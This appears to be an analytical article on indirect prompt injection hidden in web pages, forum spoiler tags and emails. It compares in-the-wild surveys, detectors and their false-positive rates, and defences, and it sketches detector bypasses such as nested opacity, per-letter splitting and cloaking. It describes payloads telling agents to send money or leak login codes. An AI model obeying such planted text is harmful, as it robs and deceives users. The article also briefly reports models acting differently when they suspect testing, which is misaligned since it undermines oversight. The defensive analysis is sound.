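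The article opens with a visible request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. The request is an instruction in outside content, placed there to protect the reader.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live examples that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. He chose them as illustrations, so their proportions cannot be taken to represent the web as a whole.

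| Survey | Data | Selection | Hiding methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, Censys, Shodan | 3,963 phrases, then manual review; 15,387 instances | 70% non-rendered, 18% non-visible in HTML elements, 2% visible, the rest gone or unreachable |
| Google | Common Crawl | Phrases, then Gemini, then manual review; no total | No breakdown |
| Unit 42 | Own telemetry | Own detections; 12 cases and no total | 37.8% visible, 19.8% in HTML attributes, 16.9% hidden with style rules such as `display:none` |
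| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | Four phrases; ten chosen cases | Four in comments, four hidden with CSS, one in metadata, one visible |

The share of visible text ranges from 2% to nearly 38%, partly because the teams counted different things. Response headers make up half of the instances in the larger survey but are not among Unit 42's main delivery methods. The teams also defined visible text differently. Two of Unit 42's visible cases are in page footers, where few visitors look, and a test that treats text outside the viewport as non-visible might have classed both as hidden.

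Reports can classify the same site differently. Unit 42 and Sewani both describe a page with instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 lists the text as hidden by CSS, while Sewani says it is in an HTML comment. The owner may have changed the page between the two visits, or Unit 42 may also use its CSS label for comments. The reports define hiding methods too loosely for their percentages to be compared.

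### Attempts and proven harm

None of these surveys shows that an instruction worked on a real user, because a crawler can record what a page contains but not the summaries people later receive. Unit 42's most elaborate case is a scam advert for "military glasses", whose page tried to get an AI reviewer's approval. One example contained 24 separate injection attempts, hidden in different ways. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker.

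Sewani concludes that every case follows the same sequence and ends in a real action, but he reports no victim, transaction or deleted file to support this. In the summary experiment by Khodayari and colleagues, models complied in only 1.6% of runs. Successful manipulation may still have gone unnoticed, particularly where the only effect was an undeserved compliment in a summary, and the surveys are poorly suited to detecting it.

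Several of Sewani's examples can also be read more innocently. Hidden text on one page falsely claims that the copyright owner forbids any answer about the page's content, and asks for a poem about corn instead. He treats this as a denial-of-service attack, but it could equally be a joke by a site owner who dislikes AI summaries. Another example tells the model not to reveal "the flag" and to send a secret key. In hacking competitions, a flag is the answer to a puzzle, so the author may have been teasing contestants who use AI to solve it.

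He takes the repeated wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more repetition but say their data does not show coordination. People also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, which would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

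The intent is clearer in email. On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing message that contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for her AI assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the hidden text could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. This real phishing campaign used much the same approach that Gibney tested in the laboratory and that Google had not seen in active attacks in July 2025. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and nothing in the account shows that it deceived an assistant.

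### The missing spoiler tags

The surveys have the weakest coverage of the places where spoiler tags are most common. Common Crawl skips pages behind login walls and sites that disallow crawlers, which Google says excludes most social media. A members-only Discord channel would not be in the archive. In its post, Google promised a separate study of injections on social media, but none appears to have been published by early October 2026.

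In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane collected 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social platform whose members are mostly autonomous AI agents. The results would therefore be a poor guide to threads that people write and ask a summariser to shorten.

Even for the forums that Common Crawl does include, the survey by Khodayari and colleagues cannot show how many instructions were behind spoiler tags, because its list of hiding methods has no entry for click-to-reveal text. Spoiler text the same colour as its bar would fail the contrast test and count as colour manipulation. An instruction in a closed FAQ answer could count as `display:none`, along with text that no button reveals. The 2,397 low-contrast cases and the 281 cases under `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` may therefore include some click-to-reveal text.

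Khodayari and colleagues found 220 instructions in user comments in Common Crawl, so at most 220 could have been behind spoiler tags that commenters added. The real number is probably much lower, since some of those comments would have been in plain view. This limit applies only to the archive and is very little evidence about Reddit or Discord. The comments were on 127 pages, but we cannot calculate a rate for forum threads because the survey does not report how many of its 1.2 billion addresses were threads.

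Some of this would be easy to settle. Khodayari and colleagues removed the web addresses from their public dataset, but other researchers can apply for the full version. Someone with access could open the surviving pages and record which instructions had a mask or button that readers could use to reveal them. A social media platform could search its own comments for the same phrases and count how many were inside spoiler markup, without needing a crawler.

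## Detecting hidden text and telling it from ordinary page design

Detecting a hidden injection requires judging both whether an ordinary reader can see a passage and whether the passage is there to manipulate a model. Software that judges only one of these will raise many false alarms.

A detector that looks only at wording will flag pages that quote injections in plain view. Many of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues threw out were of this kind. Murray notes that his own paper on PhantomLint contains many prompts, none of them hidden.

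A detector that checks only visibility will flag ordinary web design, such as closed menus and the hidden form fields where many sites keep security tokens.

Requiring both signs removes most of these false alarms, but it misses hidden false claims that have no telltale wording, such as a fake camera review. Only a check on visibility could catch those, but it would also flag every closed menu.

Search engines faced a similar problem long before AI summaries. Google's spam policy, as it stood in 2025, treated text as abusive if its author had hidden it from visitors purely to influence rankings, and gave white-on-white and off-screen text as examples. It allowed accordions (collapsed sections), tabs and text meant for screen readers. Google therefore judged hidden text by its purpose and by whether a visitor could easily reveal it, rather than by the style rule that hid it. A summariser can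 apply the same principle, but it has only a few seconds and one page to go on, whereas a search engine can judge a site over months. Exempting text that a visitor can reveal would also exempt the masked Reddit comment that hijacked Comet.

### Comparing the file with the picture

PhantomLint makes both judgements. It works in this order:

1. It splits the document into blocks. On a web page, each block is a text node, an unbroken run of text inside one element.
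2. It slides a window along each block and uses a small language model to compare the words with ten stock phrases. If nothing is close in meaning, it moves on.
3. For a suspicious block, it finds the smallest rectangle that the block occupies and cuts that rectangle out of an image of the rendered page.
4. It runs OCR (optical character recognition, which turns pictures of letters into text) on the cut-out.
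5. It lists the words that are in the file but missing from the OCR result. It reports a hidden prompt only if the missing words overlap the suspicious ones.

The rectangle has to be small, because a larger one would include any visible copy of the same phrase nearby, and the hidden copy would pass as visible. Text far off the page yields an empty picture, so all its words count as missing.

This method does not depend on how the author hid the text, because white letters, zero-size letters and a font of blank shapes all leave text in the file that is missing from the picture. It can fail when OCR picks up faint letters that no person would notice and so treats them as visible. Murray deals with this by blurring low-contrast areas before the OCR step.

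He first tried the tool on 26 documents he had made himself, 16 PDFs and 10 web pages, which together used nine ways of hiding text. It found the hidden prompt in every one. He then collected 119 real documents containing prompts, which were hidden in 113 and visible in 6. The tool flagged all 113 and none of the 6.

The perfect score on real documents is weaker evidence than it seems. Apart from 17 preprints that another researcher had already reported, Murray found his examples by searching Google for well-known injection phrases. Several of those phrases match or resemble phrases on PhantomLint's own list, so the test was unlikely to include a prompt with unusual wording. Most of the ten stock phrases are about approving papers or job candidates, and none resembles an instruction to open Gmail and copy out a password.

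To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. It flagged three, all wrongly. The OCR had failed on letters from outside the English alphabet in two of them and on very small print in the third. The false-positive rate was therefore 0.092%, but with only three false alarms, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.27%.

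He had picked this conference because its organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found no genuine ones. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

The scan took about 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. It averaged 44 seconds on the 119 real documents, many of them CVs of a page or two. That is fast enough for a conference checking submissions overnight, but too slow for someone waiting for a summary.

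There is very little evidence about web pages. Only 36 of the 3,402 documents in the evaluation were HTML. Of the 24 real web pages with hidden prompts, 20 were preprints, and the false-alarm test included no web pages. Only two real web pages had a visible prompt, too few to show how often the tool would wrongly flag an article about prompt injection. Murray also did not list click-to-reveal text among the hiding methods.

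An attacker could also exploit the way PhantomLint divides a web page. If every letter of an instruction sits in its own element, each text node holds one letter and none resembles a stock phrase, but text extraction would usually rejoin the letters for the summariser. This is an inference from the tool's design, though a similar trick has worked against another detector, the Cognitive Firewall.

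### Reading the style rules

Inspecting styles is much faster than taking screenshots and reading the text in them. Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, describe a system for AI browsers whose first layer checks the style of the element around each text node. It blocks the page if the opacity is below 0.1 or the font size is close to zero. Their design also covers text placed far off-screen, with exceptions for accessibility labels and content further down the page. The style inspection took 0.06 milliseconds on average. A small model in the browser then judges the wording of the remaining text.

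The layer did not catch much. Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 samples, of which 24% were attacks that hid text with style rules. The first layer stopped 89 samples, all of them attacks of this kind:

89 / 240 = 37%

The reported figure of 13.1% is a share of all 677 attacks, including many that didn't involve hiding. The published procedure doesn't check for layering, which some of the hidden attacks used, or for matching colours.

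There is another gap in the procedure. When an element is transparent, everything inside it is transparent too, but browsers do not pass the opacity value down. A normal paragraph inside an invisible box still reports an opacity of 1. A checker has to multiply the values all the way up the tree:

effective opacity = *o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ

The opacities of nested elements multiply, so text inside three boxes with an opacity of 0.4 each has an effective opacity of 0.4³ = 0.064, which is below the threshold even though no single box is. Lan and Kaul's published steps check only the element directly around the text, so an attacker could get past them by adding one more element. This would not work for zero-size text, because nested elements inherit font size.

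The first layer stopped none of the attacks that split instructions into single characters, but later layers, which judge wording and restrict actions, stopped them all.

Lan and Kaul report a false positive rate of 1.7% on harmless tasks, but those false positives came from the layer that restricts the agent's actions. They give no rate for the style check, which a summariser's developer would need most. That rate could be high on real sites, because a single paragraph that hasn't yet faded in has an opacity of zero and would block the whole page.

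### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following rules. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) trained one on synthetic pages. Several of them work at Perplexity, the maker of Comet. They generated HTML around text from real websites and planted an attack in about half of the pages. They also added harmless features that resemble hiding places, such as comments, hidden form fields and hidden text for accessibility. Without these distractors, a classifier could score well by treating every comment as an attack.

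They trained the model on 11,039 pages and tested it on 3,680. It caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged did contain one. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught about 80% with slightly lower precision. The false-positive rate follows from the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of attacks caught and the share of clean pages passed:

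share of clean pages passed = 2 × 0.912 − 0.841 = 0.983

So the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.7% of clean pages.

Zhang and colleagues also averaged the results of more than 20 models by where the attack was.

| Placement of the attack | Test pages | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Custom data attribute | 276 | 91.6% |
| Hidden form field | 104 | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | 127 | 90.9% |
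| Text hidden with CSS | 169 | 87.4% |
| Attributes such as alternative text | 105 | 86.8% |
| Rewritten visible paragraph | 1,028 | 74.0% to 75.4% |
| Rewritten visible list item, footer or table cell | 26 | 69.1% to 81.3% |

The models did better on hidden attacks than on visible ones, but a good part of that gap is probably due to wording rather than placement. The researchers pasted hidden attacks in directly, while for visible ones they had a language model rewrite part of the page so that the attack blended in. Across all placements, average accuracy was 84.6% for blunt commands and 75.3% for camouflaged ones. Separating the effects of wording and placement would require testing the same sentence in both hidden and visible positions.

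Placement still affects how well a trained classifier performs. When Zhang and colleagues tested on placements left out of the training data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.905 to 0.788. It fell less, to 0.863, when they left out whole types of attack, and did not fall when they tested on unfamiliar websites. The placements did not include spoiler tags or collapsed sections, so these would be new to a classifier trained this way.

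Long pages are a further problem. BrowseSafe cuts them into chunks and flags the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. With a 1% false-positive rate per chunk, and assuming independent errors, a harmless forum thread of 20 chunks would be flagged with probability:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Long threads are what people most want summarised.

A year later, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of the synthetic attacks with injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. It paired each page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so a classifier could not succeed by learning which topics attackers prefer. Two small detectors trained on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots, did well. On HTML, the text detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages, or 0.83% at a stricter setting. General-purpose models wrongly flagged more clean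 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score among them but flagged about 14%, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 4% but missed more attacks.

These scores came from fixed attacks. In another test, an automated attacker started with the original injection and rewrote it using feedback from the agent, with up to 64 attempts per task. The text detector had blocked nearly 95% of the original injections, but in 83% of the tasks the attacker succeeded with a page that the detector had passed as clean.

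The newer benchmark is of little use for judging how well detectors find hidden text. Chen and colleagues required each injection to appear in every view of the page, including the screenshot. If it did not, they moved it or dropped the pair. A comment behind a closed spoiler tag would therefore have been moved into plain view or excluded.

Some companies say their detectors check for concealed text. Anthropic says the classifiers it uses with Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, look for commands in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of an interface.

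### Evidence lost in extraction

Extracting text from a PDF, as from a web page, discards the signs that some of it was hidden. *CrackedPDFs* compared detectors that used those signs with detectors that didn't. PromptGuard, Meta's small injection classifier, caught only 25.2% of the injected PDFs from their extracted text. A detector that combined the text with features of the file's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files.

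In the *BrowseSafe* tests, PromptGuard's second version received full HTML and still caught only about 22% of attacks, so lost structure can't be the whole reason for PromptGuard's poor result. Structure alone was not enough either, since models that used only the PDFs' structure did much worse than the combined detector. This is consistent with needing both judgements, though all the PDFs were synthetic single pages.

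*CrackedPDFs* also reports that a simple model using only the words in each file got a perfect score on the test files. An audit then found that the model relied partly on marker words that the researchers' own software had added to each injection. A web benchmark could have the same flaw if all its hidden text came from a single generator.

### Eight pages in a million

Even a very low false-positive rate can swamp a detector when real attacks are rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three quantities:

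precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

Take a million web pages, of which eight contain an injection, the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found. Suppose a detector catches all eight and has PhantomLint's false-positive rate. It will also flag about 920 harmless pages:

0.00092 × 999,992 ≈ 920

precision = 8 / (8 + 920) ≈ 0.9%

Someone working through the alerts would check 115 harmless pages for every real injection. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million.

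The other detectors would do worse at the rates reported for them. In this table, every detector gets the benefit of perfect recall.

| Detector | False-positive rate | False alerts per million pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint (Murray) | 0.092% | 920 | 0.9% |
| Small text detector, strict setting (Chen and colleagues) | 0.83% | 8,300 | 0.1% |
| BrowseSafe classifier (Zhang and colleagues) | 1.7% | 17,000 | 0.05% |
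| Claude Opus 5.5 on HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 4.0% | 40,000 | 0.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra on HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 14.3% | 143,000 | 0.006% |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because its rates come from different kinds of document. The rate of eight in a million is for web pages, while PhantomLint's rate is for conference papers, which seldom hide text for honest reasons. The clean pages in the two browser benchmarks were harder than average, since the researchers either filled them with distractors or made them from pages that had once contained an injection, so those detectors would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary pages. The eight pages also include some with visible instructions or instructions in response headers. PhantomLint isn't built to report either kind, so it would raise fewer than eight true alerts.

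Chen and colleagues' data collection illustrates the same problem. They started with about 1.09 million pages that either a classifier in the browser agent had flagged or a set of text patterns had matched. Three models then voted twice each on every page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) got the four votes needed to count as injected. Some of the rejected pages came from the pattern matches, but the classifier alone had flagged about 603,000 pages, so at most about one in ten of its flags were confirmed. The voting models also make mistakes, and these figures do not include injections that both the classifier and the patterns missed.

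The same detector becomes useful where attacks are more common. If 1% of résumés contain a hidden injection, as one large study found, a false-positive rate of 0.092% gives a precision of about 92%, so a recruiter could reasonably open every flagged file.

For web pages, a developer could send flagged pages to a slower, more careful detector. If it wrongly confirmed one false alarm in a hundred, the 920 false alarms would fall to about nine, and nearly half of the remaining alerts would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but an article with injection examples in a collapsed section could easily cause a false alarm in both.

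### When visibility depends on a click

These visibility checks all assume that a page has one appearance. Spoiler tags and collapsed sections give it at least two, and a detector's result depends on which one it examines. The film club's page would show the problem if someone planted two instructions on it, one behind a spoiler tag and one in white text on a white background.

| Text | Page as loaded | Everything opened |
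|---|---|---|
| Parking advice in a collapsed section | Hidden | Visible |
| Genuine film spoiler | Hidden | Visible |
| Instruction behind a spoiler tag | Hidden | Visible |
| Instruction in white on white | Hidden | Hidden |

If the detector checks the page as loaded, the parking advice and the genuine spoiler look as suspicious as the attacks. If it opens all click-to-reveal text first, it clears the advice and the genuine spoiler, but it also clears the instruction planted behind the spoiler tag. Checking both versions separates click-to-reveal text from text that stays hidden, but it can't separate the planted spoiler from the genuine one because the two behave identically.

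The remaining clue is the wording. It may be enough to identify a command to open somebody's email as an attack, since hardly any real spoiler contains one. It is not enough to identify a false claim, because a hidden sentence such as "The manufacturer recalled this tent last spring" could be a helpful answer that its author masked for no good reason, or a competitor's invention. Finding out would require checking the claim against other sources, which is a different task from detecting hidden text.

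Opening all the hidden text on a page can also be difficult. Software can open HTML's built-in collapsed sections by setting an attribute, but custom buttons and spoiler masks may need a click or a rule written for that site, and a click can have other effects.

A site owner could also exploit the more lenient treatment of click-to-reveal text. An instruction that would otherwise count as concealed becomes technically revealable if the page has a button to show it, even if that button is the size of a full stop or labelled "Font licence details". A detector could require the button to be visible and reasonably large, but it would have more trouble judging whether a reader would want to press it.

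It might be better to check whether this reader has seen the text. An assistant inside the browser could look at the tab's current state and treat sections the user has opened as seen. But most people who ask for a summary have opened nothing, so nearly all legitimate collapsed text would still count as unseen.

### Pages that change for the scanner

A detector can examine only the copy of the page it receives. Tenable's site, for example, sent its injection only to ChatGPT's search tool. A security scanner that visited such a site would get the harmless page and report it as safe.

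Cloaking, which means serving crawlers different content from what visitors see, dates from the search-engine era. Murray traces the idea behind PhantomLint to a 2017 tool that looked for cloaking by comparing what a crawler had downloaded with what a visitor's browser displayed. Such comparisons raise false alarms because legitimate pages also differ between visits. Adverts rotate, prices change, and logged-in readers see a different front page from other visitors.

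A summariser's developer can avoid the mismatch by scanning the same copy of the page that the model will read. Zhang and colleagues designed BrowseSafe to check the raw content from a browsing tool before the agent receives it. An attacker then gains nothing by sending scanners a clean page, because the scanner and the model read the same download.

The shared copy does not show whether the user could see the text. A cloaked page can have the instruction in ordinary black letters, because the site never sends that version to human visitors. PhantomLint would render it, read the instruction by OCR and conclude that nothing was hidden. An assistant that reads the tab already open in the user's browser starts from the page the user has, so it is less exposed to cloaking than one that downloads the page again through a company's server.

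Scripts can produce a similar effect within a single copy of a page. The page could show an instruction when it loads and hide it the first time someone moves the mouse or touches the screen. An automated browser that did neither would record the instruction as visible text in a screenshot, but it would disappear before most visitors could read it.

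## Limiting what hidden text can do to a summary or an agent

No detector catches every planted passage, so developers also have to limit what the ones it misses can do. They can remove hidden text before the model reads it, or keep it and label where it came from and whether a human reader could see it. They can also train or prompt the model to treat page text as data rather than instructions, and restrict what the assistant may do after reading it.

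Suppose a reader asks an AI browser to summarise a forum thread about the last episode of a detective series. Twelve of the comments are in spoiler tags. Eleven argue about who the killer was and whether the ending made sense. The twelfth tells AI assistants to fetch a login code from the user's email and post it in the thread. It also tells them to warn the user that her streaming account is at risk and that she should ring a certain number.

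### Removing hidden text

A removal step identifies passages an ordinary reader can't see and deletes them before the model gets the page, so they can't affect its output, however persuasive they are. Figueroa, who described the false Gmail warning, recommends that Google and other AI companies do this with invisible text.

On the detective thread, removing masked text stops the planted comment completely, but it also removes the eleven honest ones, which are probably why the reader opened the thread. Her summary might cover the music and the casting and leave her thinking that nobody discussed the ending. The tool could correct that impression by noting that it had left out twelve masked comments. It could also offer a button to include them, but that would let the planted comment back in.

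Leaving out the hidden comments is right for a reader who hasn't seen the episode. A summariser that includes them may name the killer in its first sentence, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

Figueroa also suggests that companies neutralise styles that hide text in incoming mail. Unlike removal, this makes the attacker's text visible to the recipient, while the model still receives it. It would also damage some legitimate emails. For example, a newsletter's white heading on a navy banner could turn black.

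He reports no test of either proposal. The closest thing to a test of removal is Li's experiment with Office files, where ChatGPT may have resisted the hidden claims because its file reader dropped or marked the words. No published test on web pages appears to count both the attacks that removal stops and the legitimate text it deletes.

### Labelling source and visibility

A tool could instead give the model all twelve comments, labelling each as written by a forum user and noting whether it is behind a spoiler tag and whether the reader has opened it. The interface could then hide the parts of the summary that came from hidden comments and let the reader decide whether to learn the killer's name.

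This works only if the model and the interface both use the labels. The planted comment is as dangerous as before if the model ignores them, and the killer's name appears in plain text if the interface discards them.

Figueroa also proposes a standing instruction telling the model to ignore visually hidden content. This depends on labels too, because the model can't tell from stripped text which words were hidden. If the labels were there and the model followed the instruction strictly, it would skip all twelve comments, which has the same drawback as deleting them.

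Microsoft developed an early form of input marking called spotlighting, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a way to isolate untrusted inputs. In one version, the developer puts an unusual character between all the words of the outside text and tells the model that anything marked this way is data. An attacker can't escape the marking by faking a closing tag, because the marks appear throughout the text. But they show only that the text came from outside, so the honest comments and the planted one would be marked the same way.

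Later research suggests that marking may not be enough. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style mostly outweighed its label in the models they examined. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that stronger adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the target, get past defences against prompt injection. Anthropic cites their paper as a warning against relying on fixed sets of known attacks.

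The best evidence for visibility labels is indirect. Khodayari and colleagues found lower compliance with HTML than with plain text, which may or may not be due to the signs of hiding in the code. Labelling also requires a visibility check on every passage, and a wrong label could lead the model to discount an honest comment.

### Training and prompting the model

OpenAI uses an automated attacker to write injections, then trains its models to resist them while still finishing the user's task. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using such an attacker on the company's AI browser. According to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*, the attacker tests each injection in a simulation that predicts how the target would reason, then uses the result to improve the next attempt.

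OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that succeeded in the company's own automated test fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model trained partly against the same family of attackers, so some of this gain may come from practice on similar attacks. Against attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside security company, Astra's failure rate was about a third of its predecessor's.

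Prompting is easier to implement, since the developer only adds security instructions to the text the model already receives. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios, compared several defences for agents. Across 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, such instructions were the most effective single defence. Their effect on the agents' performance in ordinary work varied by model.

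Some loss of usefulness is hard to avoid, because people ask agents to follow instructions on a page. A user who says "set this up using the steps in the manual" wants the agent to follow the manual. The model has to work out which of the page's instructions fall within the user's request. The attackers in the Comet audit exploited this by presenting their steps as directions for summarising.

A well-trained model summarising the detective thread would cover the eleven honest comments and either ignore the planted one or report that somebody had planted it. It might still give away the ending. The attacker could also replace the command with a claim that hackers had broken into the streaming service. The model would then have no instruction to resist, and if it treated the comment as data, it would report the claim.

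### Published resistance figures

Anthropic published the most detailed available figures for a browser agent in its July 2026 system card (a safety report released with a model) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic ran the test itself, inside its Cowork product. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied injections for 129 web environments, and the attacker had ten attempts at each.

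With all safeguards off, 3.70% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 environments. With auto mode on, no attempt succeeded. Auto mode combines probes, which look for injected instructions in whatever the model reads, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

If the 129 environments were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence. Cowork always runs the probes, even for users who don't use auto mode, but Anthropic's browser results include no figure for the probes alone.

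On the same test without safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 failed in 31.5% of attempts, so resistance improved greatly in one model generation, though not in every model. Mythos 5 failed in 29.7% of attempts and Sonnet 5 in only 0.93%, which fits the finding in *INFUSE* that greater capability alone does not make a model robust.

| Who measured | Target | Attack set | Attempts | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
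|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5, browser | 129 environments | 10 each | Off | 3.70% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Opus 5, browser | Same | 10 each | Auto mode | None |
| Anthropic, with Gray Swan's benchmark | Opus 5, coding, tools and computer use | 1,130 attacks | Up to 15 | Off | 2.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan, with OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, coding, tools and computer use | 1,810 attacks | Up to 15 | On | 8.5% within 15 |
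| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Own automated attacks | Not stated | Not stated | 0.21% |

The two Gray Swan results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's comparison used a larger and probably somewhat harder set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both companies' comparisons, with an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. That difference looks too small to explain the whole gap between 2.0% and 8.5%, but Anthropic was comparing its own model with its competitors', and an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

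The number of attempts matters as much as the attack set. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In Anthropic's comparison, a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would have succeeded about 38% of the time, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Attempts are evidently not independent, probably because attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. Results were similarly uneven in Anthropic's coding test, where only 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success in 200 attempts. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that the success rate in a computer-use test without safeguards rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

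An attacker who plants a comment in a popular thread gets one attempt each time a reader asks for a summary. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, 5,000 summaries would produce about ten successful attacks.

These figures are already slightly old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test it includes, but warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. By November, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says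 this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Google has tried to reduce that problem for Chrome's browsing agent. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites that the agent reaches through real web addresses, so that it sees fewer signs that it is being tested. Google has been slower to publish results. In a June 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found no injection figures from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

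### Tests by outsiders

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest outside test, a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, with rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. AI companies and government institutes helped develop the benchmark, so it was not wholly independent of the companies whose models it tested.

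Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers examined seven finished browsers early in 2026, and that in four of them an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. The security company Zenity found more than 20 problems in AI browsers and extensions from five companies. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that OpenAI's Atlas had the strongest protections of the products Zenity tested, but that hidden instructions on a web page still got it to message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI has since updated Atlas.

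Neither account gives success rates, so these tests can't be compared with the developers' percentages. But they do cover whole products with logged-in accounts, which those percentages leave out.

Gray Swan's benchmark and the competition both count harmful actions, such as leaking data or making a payment. Neither would count a false sentence in a summary, so a developer could report a rate close to zero while its summariser still repeated planted warnings.

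### Brave's recommendations and limits on actions

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning. If they are right, some planted instructions will always get through, so the remaining defence is to limit what the assistant can then do.

After demonstrating the Comet attack, Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browser makers:

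1. separate the user's instructions from the page's contents, and always treat the contents as untrusted;
2. check each action that the model proposes against what the user asked for, independently of the model;
3. require the user's confirmation for sensitive actions, such as sending an email;
4. isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that nobody ends up in it by accident, and keep its permissions to a minimum.

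The first recommendation is a form of labelling, and Willison objected that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model respect the separation. That criticism is fair if the recommendation is taken on its own, but Chaikin and Sahib add that the browser must treat a model's output as potentially unsafe once the model has received both kinds of text. The other three recommendations follow from this, and they don't require the model to distinguish the two kinds.

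Any one of those three could have interrupted the theft. An independent check should have caught the assistant opening an account page, which has nothing to do with summarising a thread. A confirmation request would have shown the user a reply containing her login code just before the assistant posted it. An isolated summariser with no access to her logged-in accounts could not have read her email. Isolation looks the most dependable, because a program can enforce it without judging anyone's intentions. Trail of Bits similarly advises withholding any ability that the assistant's core task doesn't need.

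The check against the user's request is easier to fool. In the Comet audit, the assistant fetched the pieces of a supposed article, and each fetch could look consistent with the request until one opened the user's inbox. A list of approved websites can also fail, because the Comet attack sent the stolen code out through Reddit, which a tool for summarising Reddit threads has to be able to open.

Willison prefers CaMeL, a research design in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values. Ordinary software runs the plan and tracks which values came from outside. For the detective thread, the plan would be to read the page, summarise it and show the result, and no comment could add a visit to Gmail. But the second model would still write the summary and could include the planted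 warning. A fixed plan also works better when the user's request determines the steps than in open-ended browsing, where the next step depends on what the agent finds.

OpenAI has published figures on how often models caused unintended outcomes with and without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The tests used realistic email, messaging and sales software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions but no planted attacks.

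| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised purchases by the older model. It made no real difference to data disclosure by the newer one, possibly because data can leak in a step that doesn't seem to need approval. The policy also relies on the model to recognise when it applies, so an injection might stop the model from asking. A browser whose own code required the user's approval would not have this weakness.

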